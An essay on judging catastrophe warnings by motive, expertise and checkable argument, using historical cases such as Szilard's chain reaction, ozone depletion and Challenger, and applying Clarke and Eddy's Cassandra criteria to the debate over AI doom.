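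Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they share a motive. Two would-be heroes who reached their conclusions independently would raise the probability that the warning is true from 10% to about 29%. But if both warn mainly because their friends admire people who do, the second warning adds very little to the first.

A discounted warning can still be serious enough to act on. In early 1939, Enrico Fermi responded "Nuts!" to Szilard's worry about a chain reaction in uranium. When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

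### Arguments that other people can check

Experiments settled whether uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, so physicists didn't have to examine Szilard's motives or trust his judgement. Some of his wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was before they would pay for an experiment, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi then borrowed their neutron source and got the same result with an experiment of a completely different design.

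Other scientists could also check Rowland and Molina's reasoning. Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski had already reached similar conclusions about chlorine while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle. Boisjoly's warning could likewise be tested without considering his character. At a public hearing after the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman put a piece of the seal's rubber in iced water and showed that it lost its springiness.

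A motive is therefore a reason to discount someone's testimony, but not to discount an argument whose steps we can check for ourselves. However, a person with a motive may give only the evidence that suits her, so we should also look for what she left out. Ehrlich's readers could confirm that a population growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, but his mistake was about how much food farmers could grow, which most of his readers could not judge.

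The case for AI doom combines argument and testimony. Anyone can follow the argument, and researchers can test some of its premises, but no calculation leads from those premises to a p(doom) of 95% or 0.01%. A person who adopts either figure because an expert gave it is trusting that expert's judgement, so the expert's motives matter much more when assessing the figure than when assessing the argument.

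### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Most people can't check technical arguments about AI and need some way of deciding whom to trust. Clarke and Eddy offer a set of criteria, called the Cassandra coefficient, that covers the warner, the decision-makers, the danger itself, and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors and explains that an analyst applies them by subjective judgement instead of a formula.

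Clarke told Big Think that the warner matters most. He describes Cassandras as recognised experts who rely on data, have usually never predicted a disaster before, and feel personally responsible for getting people to act. Clarke and Eddy thus count a sense of mission in a warner's favour, whereas Cegłowski treats it as a reason for suspicion. Clarke also asks whether critics find fault with the data or just reject the warning without considering it.

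Because Clarke and Eddy chose their cases by looking back from disasters, they can't say how many mistaken warners also meet the criteria. Suppose 10% of warners are right, and every correct warner feels personally responsible, but so do 90% of the mistaken ones. Learning that a warner feels this way then raises the probability that she is right only from 10% to 11%.

Many of the factors, such as an off-putting personality or a situation where nobody is clearly in charge, are also better at explaining why officials ignore a warning than at showing whether it is true. They might help someone find neglected warnings, but false warnings can be neglected for the same reasons.

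Even expertise is a less reliable guide than it seems. Judging warners by their expertise might have kept people from believing Ehrlich's mistaken forecast, since he was an expert on butterflies, not agriculture. But it might also have led them to ignore Rowland and Molina, who were new to atmospheric chemistry, and Szilard, who had never worked in nuclear physics when he thought of the chain reaction.

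Bayesian Investor's reviewer tried the criteria on the warnings about Madoff, one of the book's own examples, and found that they would have led him to give those warnings fairly low priority. He began to apply the criteria to several other cases, including al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, and answered "maybe" to each. Clarke and Eddy might score the same cases differently, which is a weakness in a method that depends on judgement.

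The book applies the criteria to seven possible future catastrophes, including one caused by AI, with Yudkowsky as the potential Cassandra. Yudkowsky, who wrote Harry's speech about heroic responsibility, would easily meet the criterion of feeling responsible, but that gives a sceptic little reason to accept his warning. Clarke's question about the critics is more useful because it directs attention back to the evidence. A critic who says only that believers in AI doom want to be heroes has rejected the warning without identifying an error in it. Cegłowski's criticism is stronger because he also makes arguments about the machines themselves.
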